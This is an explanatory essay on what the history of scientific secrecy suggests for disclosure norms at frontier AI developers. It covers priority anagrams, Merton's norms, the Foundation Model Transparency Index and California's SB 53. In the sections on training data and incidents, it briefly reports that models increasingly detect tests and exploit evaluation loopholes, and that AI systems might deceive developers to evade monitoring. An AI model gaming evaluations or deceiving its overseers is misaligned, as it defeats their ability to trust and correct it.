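# What the history of scientific secrecy suggests about disclosure norms in frontier AI

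## What counts as secrecy in science, and how can a disclosure regime be judged?

Scientific secrecy is the deliberate concealment of research from people who could otherwise learn of it. A paper that goes unread in an obscure journal is not secret, because nobody meant to hide it. Many arrangements lie between silence and full publication. Some early astronomers announced discoveries as scrambled letters, to stake a claim without revealing what they had found. Guilds passed recipes only to their apprentices. Governments have classified whole branches of physics. People who find a flaw in software often tell its maker some weeks before they tell everyone else. A disclosure regime is the set of rules and habits that determines who learns what about a piece of research, and when.

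Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now run disclosure regimes too. They publish some things, withhold others, and show certain documents only to governments or outside assessors. Older fields made similar choices over four centuries, and the consequences are on record in a fair number of cases.

### What can be disclosed, and to whom

"Open" and "secret" are too coarse to describe most real cases, because the owner of a piece of research can release its parts separately. These parts include the fact that a result exists, the method that produced it, the evidence that lets others check the claim, and the hazards the researchers know about.

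A March 2026 announcement from Google separated these unusually clearly, disclosing the result, the evidence and the hazard but withholding the method. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, reported that a future quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies with roughly a twentieth of the physical qubits (the machine's basic units of memory) that earlier estimates required. One version of the attack needs fewer than 1,200 error-corrected qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, which are computationally demanding operations. They described the hazard and advised cryptocurrency holders to take precautions such as not reusing exposed wallet addresses and moving to quantum-resistant systems. They withheld the circuits (the sequences of quantum operations) and instead published a zero-knowledge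 proof, a cryptographic construction that lets outsiders verify a claim without learning the secret behind it.

The evidence was included because an alarming estimate that nobody can check may itself work as an attack on a cryptocurrency, whose value rests partly on public confidence. Without evidence, readers would also find it hard to tell a hazard notice from a rumour.

Hiding the existence of a result is harder than it looks. In *States of Secrecy*, Vermeir and Margócsy (2012) describe how the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed in 1941 that American researchers had suddenly become secretive about nuclear physics, and inferred that an atomic bomb might be possible.

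Disclosures can also differ in who receives them. Colleagues want a result so they can test it or build on it, and competitors want it so they can get ahead. These are often the same people, so keeping a result from rivals may also keep it from the person best qualified to criticize it. Inspectors see material on agreed terms and usually may not pass it on. Governments can demand it and act on it. The public includes most of the people a hazard might hurt, but it can seldom check the technical claims. Even within one of these audiences, a secret may be meant for only a few people. Vermeir and Margócsy describe how Henry Oldenburg, a seventeenth-century scientific correspondent, sent Samuel Hartlib a secret to share only with the chemist Robert Boyle, who would surely tell only Lady Ranelagh, who could be trusted to keep it.

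Modern law draws such lines too. California's frontier AI statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. They confidentially send a state emergency office their summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, and those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

### Merton's norms and the historians' reply

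*The Normative Structure of Science*, by the American sociologist Robert Merton (1942), is the best-known case against secrecy in science. It describes four norms that scientists feel bound by. Universalism requires them to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. "Communism", which Merton put in quotation marks, means that findings belong to the community and the discoverer keeps only the credit. Disinterestedness makes scientists answerable to their peers, whatever their private motives. Organised scepticism requires them to suspend judgement and test beliefs against evidence and logic.

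Merton wrote of shared ownership that "Secrecy is the antithesis of this norm". His argument holds even if scientists are not generous, because recognition is the only property a scientist holds in a discovery, and recognition depends on publication. Ambition therefore pushes results into the open, though it also produces quarrels over priority, the credit for having been first. The norm also shows in how people judged Henry Cavendish, who made important discoveries in the eighteenth century and left many of them unpublished. They admired his talent but thought his silence selfish.

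Merton also believed that fraud was almost absent from science, which he attributed to fellow experts being able to verify results rather than to scientists' characters. He expected more evasion and more abuse of expert authority where scientists deal mainly with laypeople, who cannot check the results. His claim about fraud seems optimistic today, but his reasoning holds up better. It implies that a disclosure regime that prevents competent experts from checking claims removes much of the reason to trust those claims.

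He also acknowledged that not everyone shared everything. He saw a clear conflict between common ownership of knowledge and private ownership of technology, and quoted an 1897 American court ruling that an inventor may withhold an invention from the public. Some scientists, including Einstein, patented their work so that it would stay available for public use.

Merton described openness as an ideal of science, which he inferred partly from the indignation that breaches provoke. Vermeir and Margócsy are therefore a little hard on him when they open their reply by saying that the study of scientific secrecy began with the statement that it did not exist. They are fairer in complaining that historians then repeated for decades that science is open and technology secretive, as if the ideal described practice. Meanwhile, scientists were becoming more guarded. Vermeir and Margócsy cite a survey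 in which half of scientists felt safe discussing their ongoing work with others in 1966, compared with 26% in 1998.

When historians did turn to secrecy, they mostly treated a secret as property guarded for profit or national security. Vermeir and Margócsy think this leaves out half the subject. Drawing on the sociologists Georg Simmel and Max Weber, they describe secrecy as a relation between people. Those who share a secret become a group, outsiders know they are excluded, and degrees of access become ranks. In the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, General Leslie Groves compartmentalised work, giving each worker only the information needed for their own task. Research groups at the same laboratory could not openly discuss findings with one another. Gordin (2023), in *Afterword*, observes that the designers of such systems tend to reason like sociologists,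 sorting people into insiders and outsiders. Soviet officials used classifications that rose from "secret" to "absolutely secret" to "absolutely secret of special importance".

On this view, something can be open and secret at once, so the two are not opposite ends of a scale. Vermeir (2012), in *Openness versus secrecy*, gives the example of a coded book that anyone can buy but only the few readers given the key can understand. Volume can also conceal information, as when cigarette companies paid for masses of pseudoscience to bury the real findings about smoking. Gordin describes the town criers of fourteenth-century Valencia, who loudly announced that a meeting would take place but withheld its subject until it was over. A long public document can conceal information in the same ways, so page counts are a poor measure of openness.

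The reply can go too far. Vermeir and Margócsy suggest that a secret's content is often irrelevant to how secrecy works, which is plausible for an esoteric brotherhood but much less so for a weapon design. Flerov, after all, correctly guessed the secret behind the silence. Their account is strongest on what happens to people who bear a risk but rank too low to be told about it, a subject Merton hardly discusses.

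### Three tests

Three questions make it possible to compare regimes as far apart as a guild and an AI laboratory.

- **Were errors corrected?** A regime passes if somebody found its false claims and faulty designs and a repair followed, preferably before anyone had relied on them. Evidence, and usually method, must reach a person with both the skill and a motive to look for faults.
- **Were exposed people warned in time?** What counts is whether those at risk learned of the hazard while they could still act. They rarely need the method. A warning that arrives after the exposure fails, however complete it is.
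- **Was dangerous capability kept from spreading?** Permanent containment is a great deal to ask, so delay counts, provided that somebody used the time to prepare. Knowledge alone may not be enough to do harm, since an attacker can also need materials, machines or skill.

The first question follows from Merton's account of checking, and the second from the ranks that Vermeir and Margócsy describe. The strongest arguments for secrecy concern the third question, and neither account helps much with it.

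A regime can do well on one test and badly on another, as Google's did. It did well on warning, because cryptocurrency holders learned of the danger, and were advised what to do, before anyone had a machine able to carry out the attack. It also did fairly well on error correction. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a rival proof with better figures than either of Google's, at 8.3 million operations against 17 million. Bugs in Google's proof code had let invalid circuits pass as valid, and outsiders could find them because the code was public. Google patched the code, and its scientific claims were unaffected.

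The method stayed secret for about two months. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) then set out circuits that do the same job with around 1.5% more qubits and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates, and the code to reproduce them was published. Craig Gidney, who had found the original improvement at Google, responded at once in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), where he congratulated Schrottenloher and concluded, "We should just publish openly." The spread of the method did not give thieves the ability to steal, because they would need a large quantum computer to run the circuits.

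### The parts of a frontier AI model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It is software that has learned patterns from very large amounts of data and can write text, program and do many other tasks. California's statute sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training run and later modifications. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. After the initial training, developers improve and shape what the model does through further work called post-training. The report finds that recent gains have increasingly come from post-training and from using more computing power when the model is used.

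A developer can keep several parts of this secret, and the reasons for doing so differ from part to part.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever holds them can run and alter it. They don't fit well into the division between result, method, evidence and hazard, because they are closer to a finished device than to a description of one. Anyone who steals a copy has the capability itself, and nobody can recall weights once they are public, so containment matters most here.

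Training methods are ideas, which spread through papers and the people who know them. Google's circuits leaked through a paper. Four months before the announcement, Gidney and colleagues had published a space-saving way of multiplying numbers for a different quantum algorithm, and Schrottenloher read it and saw the connection. An AI company that hides one technique may likewise have to hide related ones.

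Disclosing training data matters mainly for error correction. Outsiders who cannot see what a model learned from have trouble telling whether it solved a test problem or remembered the answer. A test score alone is weak evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Readers therefore also need to know how the developer ran the test.

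Finally, incidents are hazards that have already appeared. California's definition of a critical incident includes a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Silence about such an event protects the developer's reputation, but it keeps dangerous knowledge from others only if an account of the event would also explain how to repeat it. A developer can also keep a whole model secret while its own staff use it, so outsiders do not know to ask about it.

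### What old cases cannot prove

History provides uneven evidence about secrecy. Gordin points out that historians can study past secrets only where the documents survive and no state or corporation still keeps them locked up. If a chemist in 1930 had found something terrible and burned the notes, and nobody had ever rediscovered it, containment would have succeeded perfectly, but the case would not appear in any book.

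The cases that become famous tend to be failures. Leaks, poisonings and lawsuits produce testimony and documents, while a warning that arrives in time leaves little record. This makes secrecy look leakier and more harmful than it may have been. Some bias also runs the other way, because the harm done by open publication can go unrecorded when a criminal learns a technique from a journal and doesn't disclose the source.

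Above all, no case has a control group. Gidney attributes the rediscovery of the circuits to the team's own earlier papers, which had given away the key ideas, but also expects zero-knowledge proofs to fail in general as a way of announcing a result while withholding its method. This is because the announcement draws attention to a tiny field, and simply knowing that a solution exists is sometimes enough to find it. Gidney may be right, but the events of 2026 are a poor test of that claim. The multiplication paper was already in print, so the two months may reflect that slip more than the effect of the announcement. Nobody can rerun the spring of 2026 with the paper unpublished or with Google silent. A well-documented case can establish that a regime failed and how, and dates can rule out some explanations, but counting the famous examples on each side will not establish how often such regimes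 fail.

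## What do frontier AI developers publish and withhold today?

For most of the 2010s, AI companies published their research much more freely than technology companies usually do, because this helped them hire. According to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, they recruited academics from universities by offering higher pay and promising to let them keep publishing their breakthroughs. Universities and rival companies then built on the results. In 2017, for example, Google researchers published the design of the Transformer, a type of neural network that underlies most of today's large language models. OpenAI adopted it for GPT, in which the "T" stands for "Transformer."

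The bargain weakened after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and AI research began quickly turning into products. Leading companies started asking employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers.

### The GPT-4 report and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, describes GPT-4 as a Transformer trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. OpenAI withheld nearly everything else about how it built the model, including its size, hardware, computing power and dataset construction. It cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

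The report is still long, and most of it covers GPT-4's capabilities and risks. Shortly after training began, OpenAI used much smaller models to forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. One chart shows that the forecast was accurate, but the chart gives computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't tell how much computing power OpenAI used to train the model.

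OpenAI also disclosed some awkward facts. It searched the training data for questions from the exams it was using as tests, rescored each exam without the questions it found, and reported the lower of the two scores. It also found that parts of BIG-bench, a public test collection, had slipped into the training data, and dropped that collection from its results. This was real error correction, but only OpenAI could do it. Nobody outside the company could see the data or tell whether it had caught every case.

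OpenAI planned to show selected third parties more of the details it had withheld, and they would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

Google became more restrictive later. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had introduced stricter vetting of papers. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) and Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* both relay that story, and the second adds that the company now delays papers it considers strategic by six months. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now." All of this rests on one newspaper's interviews, so it is less certain than OpenAI's own account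 of what it left out. An embargo is also milder than permanent silence, though six months is long enough for others to get there first, since rivals matched Google's secret quantum circuits in only about two months.

Some safety documents have also come out late. At an international summit in 2024, Google and other companies promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks. But when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it published no model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. A six-page card followed three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

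### Measuring disclosure

The most systematic evidence about the industry as a whole comes from an annual scoring exercise, whose newest edition appeared in December 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) uses the public record to score 13 companies that develop foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can adapt to many tasks. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release; and 36 cover what happens once people use it.

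Seven companies submitted their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers searched for published information. Two people scored each answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or publish more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The average final score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle of the range. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one.

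Companies disclosed least about the resources that went into their models. On average they earned 9 of the 34 points in this category, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each. Only IBM named the sources of the data it licensed. Nine companies named the firm that supplied their computing power, but only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, said how much they had used.

They were more forthcoming about test results, though often in a form that nobody could check:

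- Twelve of the 13 published tests of their models' abilities, but only two released the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat them.
- Four tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Only IBM did so in a way that others could reproduce.
- Eight listed the safeguards they had trained into their models, and three published evidence on how well these worked.
- None adequately disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the tests.

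The last finding is especially damaging for error correction, because outsiders can't tell whether a model solved a test's problems or memorized the answers. It may also be a step backwards, since OpenAI had published figures two years earlier on the overlap between GPT-4's exam questions and its training data, though the Index may require more than those figures provided.

Some information was public but hard to find. For the six companies without their own reports, the researchers also had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. It found information the human team had missed on an average of 13 questions per company, mostly about policies and the use of models after release. The agent made mistakes too, and experts had to check what it found. Still, an ordinary customer would surely miss more than a team that studies disclosure for a living.

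#### Are companies becoming more secretive?

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Much of that movement comes from how the researchers measured it.

Much of the 2024 rise came from a new procedure in which the researchers asked companies to write reports, and the companies used them to publish information they had never published before. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that 30% of companies agreed to submit reports in 2025, down from 74%. One company that declined said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. The researchers also rewrote the questions, made several harder, and added four companies, all of which scored below the average.

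Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not for its 2025 model. Fewer companies described the stages of training. Individual companies' scores are weaker evidence because the harder questions affect them too, but Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while those of Amazon, Anthropic and Google fell by single digits. Overall, it appears that disclosure did not improve between 2023 and 2025, and several important companies seem to have become more guarded.

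The Index also goes out of date quickly. It covers the models that companies regarded as their flagships in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Newer models have since replaced them. California's disclosure law had not yet come into force at the time.

### Open weights are a different kind of openness

Some companies let anyone download their model weights. Meta, IBM, AI21 Labs and the leading Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba did this with their flagship models in the Index. Users can run these models on their own machines, alter them and examine them, and they don't need the developer's permission to look for faults.

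These five companies scored higher on average than the eight that kept their weights private, mostly because of IBM and AI21 Labs. Alibaba scored 26 and DeepSeek 32, both below the average for all 13 companies. The figures below, from Wan and colleagues, show the percentage of questions on which each company disclosed enough to earn a point. Some topics have only four or five questions, so one answer can change a company's score on that topic by 20 or 25 points.

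| Company | Weights | Basic information about the model | Training compute | Risks | Safeguards in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Public | 75% | 44% | 20% | 20% |
| Alibaba | Public | 75% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Google | Private | 0% | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| Anthropic | Private | 25% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| OpenAI | Private | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |

The Chinese developers released their models' weights and a fair amount about the design, but little about the hazards. OpenAI and Anthropic generally withheld the weights and design details and published more about hazards. An engineer who wants to understand or improve a large model would therefore learn more from DeepSeek than from Anthropic, whose publications are more useful to someone worried about how a model might help a criminal. Google scored no better than DeepSeek on risks, so keeping weights private does not by itself lead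 a company to disclose more about them.

Open-weight releases also leave out a lot. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires for open-source AI. Full release is possible, as a public consortium in Switzerland showed when it trained a national model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and training code. Commercial developers rarely publish this much, and weights alone don't show whether a model saw its test questions during training.

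How soon dangerous capabilities spread depends largely on how far open models trail closed ones. Mozilla reported that at the start of September 2026, the four highest-scoring models on a widely used index of abilities were closed and the next four were open or due to be. Using data from two research groups, it estimated that open models typically trail by about four months. If the lag is similar for dangerous abilities, withholding a model's weights gives society roughly four months to prepare before anyone with enough hardware can run a comparable model. The lag is a poor measure of how well secrecy works, since open developers may catch up through their own research and would do so at some speed anyway. Safeguards might also make an open model less dangerous than its general scores suggest, though users can alter a model they have downloaded.

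### What the law makes public

Until recently, almost all of this disclosure was voluntary. That changed for the largest developers on January 1, 2026, when California's frontier AI statute, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). The statute requires two public documents.

The first is a safety framework, which companies with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow. In it, a company must explain how it decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does about such a model, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside assessors. If the company materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

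The second is a report on each new frontier model, due no later than the model's release. For smaller developers, it contains mostly basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the longer document on abilities and safeguards that many companies already publish, can serve as the report. Google's three-week delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably violate this deadline today, even though Google called the release a preview, because the law defines deployment to include making a model available for third parties to use.

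The law does not require developers to publish the details that OpenAI withheld in 2023, such as a model's size, design or computing power, although an older California law requires some documentation of training data. It also covers only catastrophic risks, which must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as help with a biological weapon. The law does not cover a chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice, one at a time.

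The reporting rules also leave a gap for models that a company uses only internally, because the company doesn't have to publish a report until it gives outsiders access to the model. Its framework must describe in general terms how it manages the risks of internal use, but the summaries it sends to the state are confidential.

Companies may also redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. This is better than silent omission because readers at least know that something is missing. But companies may limit this explanation if a full one would defeat the purpose of the redaction, and the trade secret category is broad enough to cover many facts a critic would want.

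Where outsiders cannot verify a developer's claims, the law relies partly on punishment. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties against developers that make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This discourages lying but doesn't help much with honest mistakes, the kind of error that scientific criticism is best at finding.

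New York (with its RAISE Act) and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws. All three states' laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by AEI, a Washington think tank.

Congress may override state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) described a House proposal in June, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft in September that would also override state laws. The Senate draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. To use that power, the government would presumably need to see more than the public does, so such a law could shift disclosure from the public to officials even if it made regulation stricter.

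The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks companies to tell regulators more than the public. The code is voluntary, and companies sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models could pose systemic risks send a safety framework and detailed model reports to the European Commission's AI Office. They publish summarised versions only where necessary to assess or reduce those risks, and may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. Separately, the Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Wan and colleagues found slightly higher transparency scores among companies that had signed the code, mainly because they disclosed more about the use of their models. Since companies choose whether to sign, signatories may already have been more transparent.

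### The reasons for withholding

California lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. These grounds closely match the reasons developers give for withholding information, since trade secrets concern competition, cybersecurity largely concerns theft, and public safety concerns misuse.

In 2023, OpenAI cited both competition and safety for withholding details, without saying which reason applied to which detail. The two reasons justify different secrets. Safety may justify hiding a training method that would help a reckless rival build a dangerous model. It is much harder to see how a terrorist would benefit from knowing how much electricity a training run used, or what share of the test questions a model had already seen. A competitor might learn something from the first figure, and critics would certainly use the second.

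Companies now say more than they once did about the more specific risk of theft. At the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that had made security commitments to the Biden administration had published nothing about how they were keeping them, according to earlier research that Wan and colleagues cite. In the 2025 Index, eight of 13 companies described their measures against theft of model weights. They included Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues believe that disclosure at this level does little or no harm to security, and the two companies' behaviour supports that view.

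Companies have less reason to volunteer their less flattering motives for withholding information. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data, and that publishing evidence of risks could help injured customers sue. Outsiders have inferred these motives from companies' incentives, but they fit the pattern that companies publish tests of ability, which help sell a model, more often than tests of risk.

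Wan and colleagues also argue that the wide spread in scores shows that secrecy is largely a choice, since IBM answered every question about its resources. The comparison is a little unfair to frontier developers. IBM estimated the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, a small fraction of what a leading system costs. A company that has invested far more has more to lose if a rival copies its methods. IBM's example is better evidence on the questions where cost hardly matters. For instance, IBM published a risk evaluation that others could reproduce, and much richer companies did not.

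The table below draws on the Index and California's law to summarise common practice among developers of leading closed models. Companies differ, and some show outside evaluators much more than the middle column lists.

| Information | Usually public | Shown to selected outsiders | Usually kept inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | General description of protection against theft | Rarely shared | The weights |
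| Design and training methods | Broad type of model | Occasional technical briefings | Size, detailed design, training code |
| Training data | General kinds of source | Rarely shared | Licensed sources, exact mixture, overlap with tests |
| Training compute | Supplier of computing power | Rarely shared | Amount, energy use, cost |
| Tests of ability | Scores | Early access for some evaluators | Code and prompts for repeating the tests |
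| Catastrophic risks | Safety framework and summaries of assessments | Fuller reports for some evaluators | Redacted passages and much of the underlying evidence |
| Safeguards | List of measures | Testing by some evaluators | Most evidence of how well they work |
| Internal use of models | General policy for managing the risks | Summaries of risk assessments, for California officials | Full assessments and details of use |
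| Serious incidents | Cases the company chooses to publish | Reports to California officials | Most events below the legal threshold |
| Use by customers | Rules on permitted use | Rarely shared | Detailed figures on how much people use a model |

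## How did early scientists claim priority without revealing their work?

An AI company that publishes a model's test scores but hides its training methods gets credit for the result without helping its rivals. Mathematicians and astronomers in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries wanted much the same thing. They had no scientific journals for most of that period, so they used oaths, anagrams and sealed packets.

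### A secret under oath

The Italian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia built his reputation partly on public contests in which two scholars set each other problems, so he gained more by keeping a new method secret than by publishing it. In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior challenged him with thirty problems that all reduced to cubic equations of the form x³ + px = q. Fior had learned the solution from his teacher, Scipione del Ferro of Bologna, who never published it. Tartaglia found it independently shortly before the deadline and won.

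Tartaglia's method for solving x³ + px = q replaces the one unknown with two, u and v, whose difference is q and whose product is (p/3)³. Finding them takes only a quadratic equation, and x is then the cube root of u minus the cube root of v. For x³ + 6x = 20, u is √108 + 10 and v is √108 − 10, so x is 2. Anyone can check this by putting 2 back into the equation, since 8 + 12 = 20. Tartaglia could therefore prove that he had a working method without revealing it, much as Google did with its quantum circuits in 2026.

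In 1539 Girolamo Cardano, a physician and mathematician in Milan, persuaded Tartaglia to share his method for solving cubic equations. By Tartaglia's account, Cardano swore on the Gospels never to publish it. Cardano's student Lodovico Ferrari used the method to solve equations of the fourth degree, but the two men could not publish that solution without revealing the method for cubics. In 1543 they went to Bologna and found the same method among del Ferro's papers. Cardano decided that this released him from the oath, and he published the method in *Ars Magna* in 1545, crediting both del Ferro and Tartaglia. Tartaglia accused him of breaking his word, but mathematicians still call the solution Cardano's formula.

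### Saturn in 37 letters

Early scientists could use an anagram to claim priority without relying on anyone's promise. The discoverer summed up the finding in a sentence, scrambled the letters, and printed the result or sent it to several people. If a rival later announced the same finding, the discoverer could unscramble the sentence and point to the anagram's date. According to the British Society for the History of Mathematics' *Scientific Challenges and Encryption of Discoveries in the 17th Century Rational Mechanics*, scientists mainly used anagrams when they needed more time to perfect a finding.

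In July 1610 Galileo saw what he took to be three bodies where Saturn should be, a large one with a smaller one on each side. He told the Medici court in Florence, his new patrons, and asked them to keep it quiet. In August he sent out this:

smaismrmilmepoetaleumibunenugttauiras

The solution to Galileo's anagram is *Altissimum planetam tergeminum observavi*, "I have observed the highest planet to be triple". The highest planet was Saturn, the most distant then known. The letters of the anagram match the solution because Latin writers treated u and v as one letter.

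Johannes Kepler, the emperor's mathematician in Prague, rearranged the letters of Galileo's anagram into *Salve umbistineum geminatum Martia proles*, an odd line that means roughly "Hail, twin companions, children of Mars". He thought Galileo had found two moons of Mars. The historian Mario Biagioli (2012) points out in *From ciphers to confidentiality* that Kepler had suggested such moons a few months earlier, so he probably read his own guess into the letters. (Mars does have two moons, but nobody saw them until 1877.) Kepler printed his attempt, and others, including the English mathematician Thomas Harriot, also tried to solve the anagram.

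Kepler's answer was wrong, but it used the same 37 letters as Galileo's. Those letters have about 10³³ possible orders. Nearly all are gibberish, but at least two make passable Latin. In principle, Galileo could have waited to see which planet had companions and then presented the matching sentence as his solution.

Galileo's own interpretation was also wrong, since Saturn has a ring. For about three months, until he gave the anagram's solution on 13 November, other astronomers could not correct him because they did not know which planet to look at. The right explanation still took about another 45 years. Poor telescopes, rather than secrecy, account for much of that delay. Galileo's magnified only about twenty or thirty times and blurred the ring into two blobs. He was baffled when the blobs vanished in 1612, as the ring turned edge-on to Earth.

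In March 1655 the Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens discovered Saturn's moon Titan. He announced it in an anagram and published the solution the next year. In March 1656 he printed a second anagram, this time listing the letters in alphabetical order, beginning with seven a's and five c's. In 1659 he revealed that it described a thin, flat ring that surrounds Saturn without touching it and is tilted to the plane of Earth's orbit. A better telescope was only part of the reason he succeeded, because he thought of the ring when it was almost edge-on and hard to see. He also had decades of other astronomers' published drawings to explain.

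This time secrecy did cause a delay. Huygens told the French writer Jean Chapelain the answer in 1658, but most astronomers waited three years for it. Meanwhile, Christopher Wren in England developed a rival theory, which he dropped when he learned of the ring. Huygens used that time to watch the ring open again as he expected, so his caution had some value, but other astronomers could have watched for this too if they had known about the ring.

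An anagram could also protect an incomplete discovery. In December 1610 Galileo sent out another anagram, about the phases of Venus, and revealed its solution three weeks later. Biagioli notes that if a rival had announced the phases before Galileo completed his observations, Galileo could have revealed the solution then and still claimed the discovery. The English experimenter Robert Hooke took even less risk. He printed four anagrams in a book in 1675, later explained the one that contained his law of springs, and left others unexplained.

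### What a modern hash does better

In modern cryptography, this kind of device is called a commitment. Biagioli quotes a comparison with a locked safe, in which the sender writes down a value, locks it in the safe, hands the safe over and keeps the key. The recipient must be unable to read the value, and the sender must be unable to change it. Kepler's solution shows that an anagram can fail the second requirement. The first is also hard to guarantee, because the author wants many witnesses to the date, and each one might crack the cipher.

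A cryptographic hash is much stronger on both counts. It turns a file of any length into a short string (64 characters for the common standard SHA-256). Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A scientist can add random characters to a paper, so that rivals cannot check guesses against the hash, and post the hash somewhere with a reliable date. After the scientist releases the paper and the random characters, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. The physicist David Brewster complained in 1847 that many discoveries would not fit properly into an anagram, but a hash can cover a long proof as easily as a sentence.

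A published hash shows only that a text existed by a certain date. Anyone can hash a false claim as easily as a true one, and critics can't test the claim until the author releases the text. Google's zero-knowledge proof went further because it let outsiders check the claim itself.

### Sealed notes and dated journals

The Royal Society in London began accepting sealed notes in 1668, and the Academy of Sciences in Paris adopted the practice too. An author wrote out a discovery and handed it over in a sealed packet, which the academy dated and stored. This solved the problem of ambiguous letters, but it also made it easier to keep a discovery secret. According to Biagioli, people expected the author of a cipher to solve it eventually, whereas a sealed note was an insurance policy that the author hoped never to use. In 1860 the Paris academy gave itself the right to open unclaimed notes after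 a hundred years, but many are still sealed.

In March 1665, Henry Oldenburg, the Royal Society's secretary, started the *Philosophical Transactions*, which gave authors a public date for their claims but required them to share those claims with readers. As Merton later argued, ambitious scientists now had more reason to disclose their work than to hide it, although the older, secretive ways of claiming priority survived for decades.

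By the nineteenth century, scientists established priority mainly by publishing. In 1846 British astronomers claimed a share in the discovery of Neptune for John Couch Adams, who had calculated the planet's position but told only a few people. Urbain Le Verrier had published his calculation in France. The French physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot told Adams, "The discovery belongs to him, who proclaimed and published it to all".

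### Why publish, and why wait?

The economic historian Paul David, in *The Historical Origins of 'Open Science'* (2008), traced this openness to princely courts. Princes wanted distinguished scholars around them but could not judge new mathematics themselves, so they relied on the reputations scholars earned among other experts by showing their work. In Vermeir and Margócsy's summary, David's thesis is that patronage rewarded open publication.

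Galileo's career fits David's explanation well, since he published his discovery of Jupiter's moons, named them after the Medici, and got a post at their court. But his patrons also heard about Saturn while other astronomers were still puzzling over his anagram, so patronage could reward exclusive news too. Tartaglia's contests suggest another limit, because when an answer can be checked without the method, a scholar can impress people and still keep the method secret. David's explanation seems strongest where experts have to see the work before they can admire it.

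Biagioli argues that much apparent secrecy in science came from fear of losing priority before publication, rather than from scientists' values or a wish for profit. Scientists meant to publish, but they feared the people who handled their claims as well as their direct rivals. An editor or referee might steal an idea from a manuscript, and a patent clerk might leak one. Biagioli thinks every system for registering discoveries has this weakness, because somebody has to receive the claim before it becomes public. Anagrams reduced the danger because a witness could receive one without understanding it.

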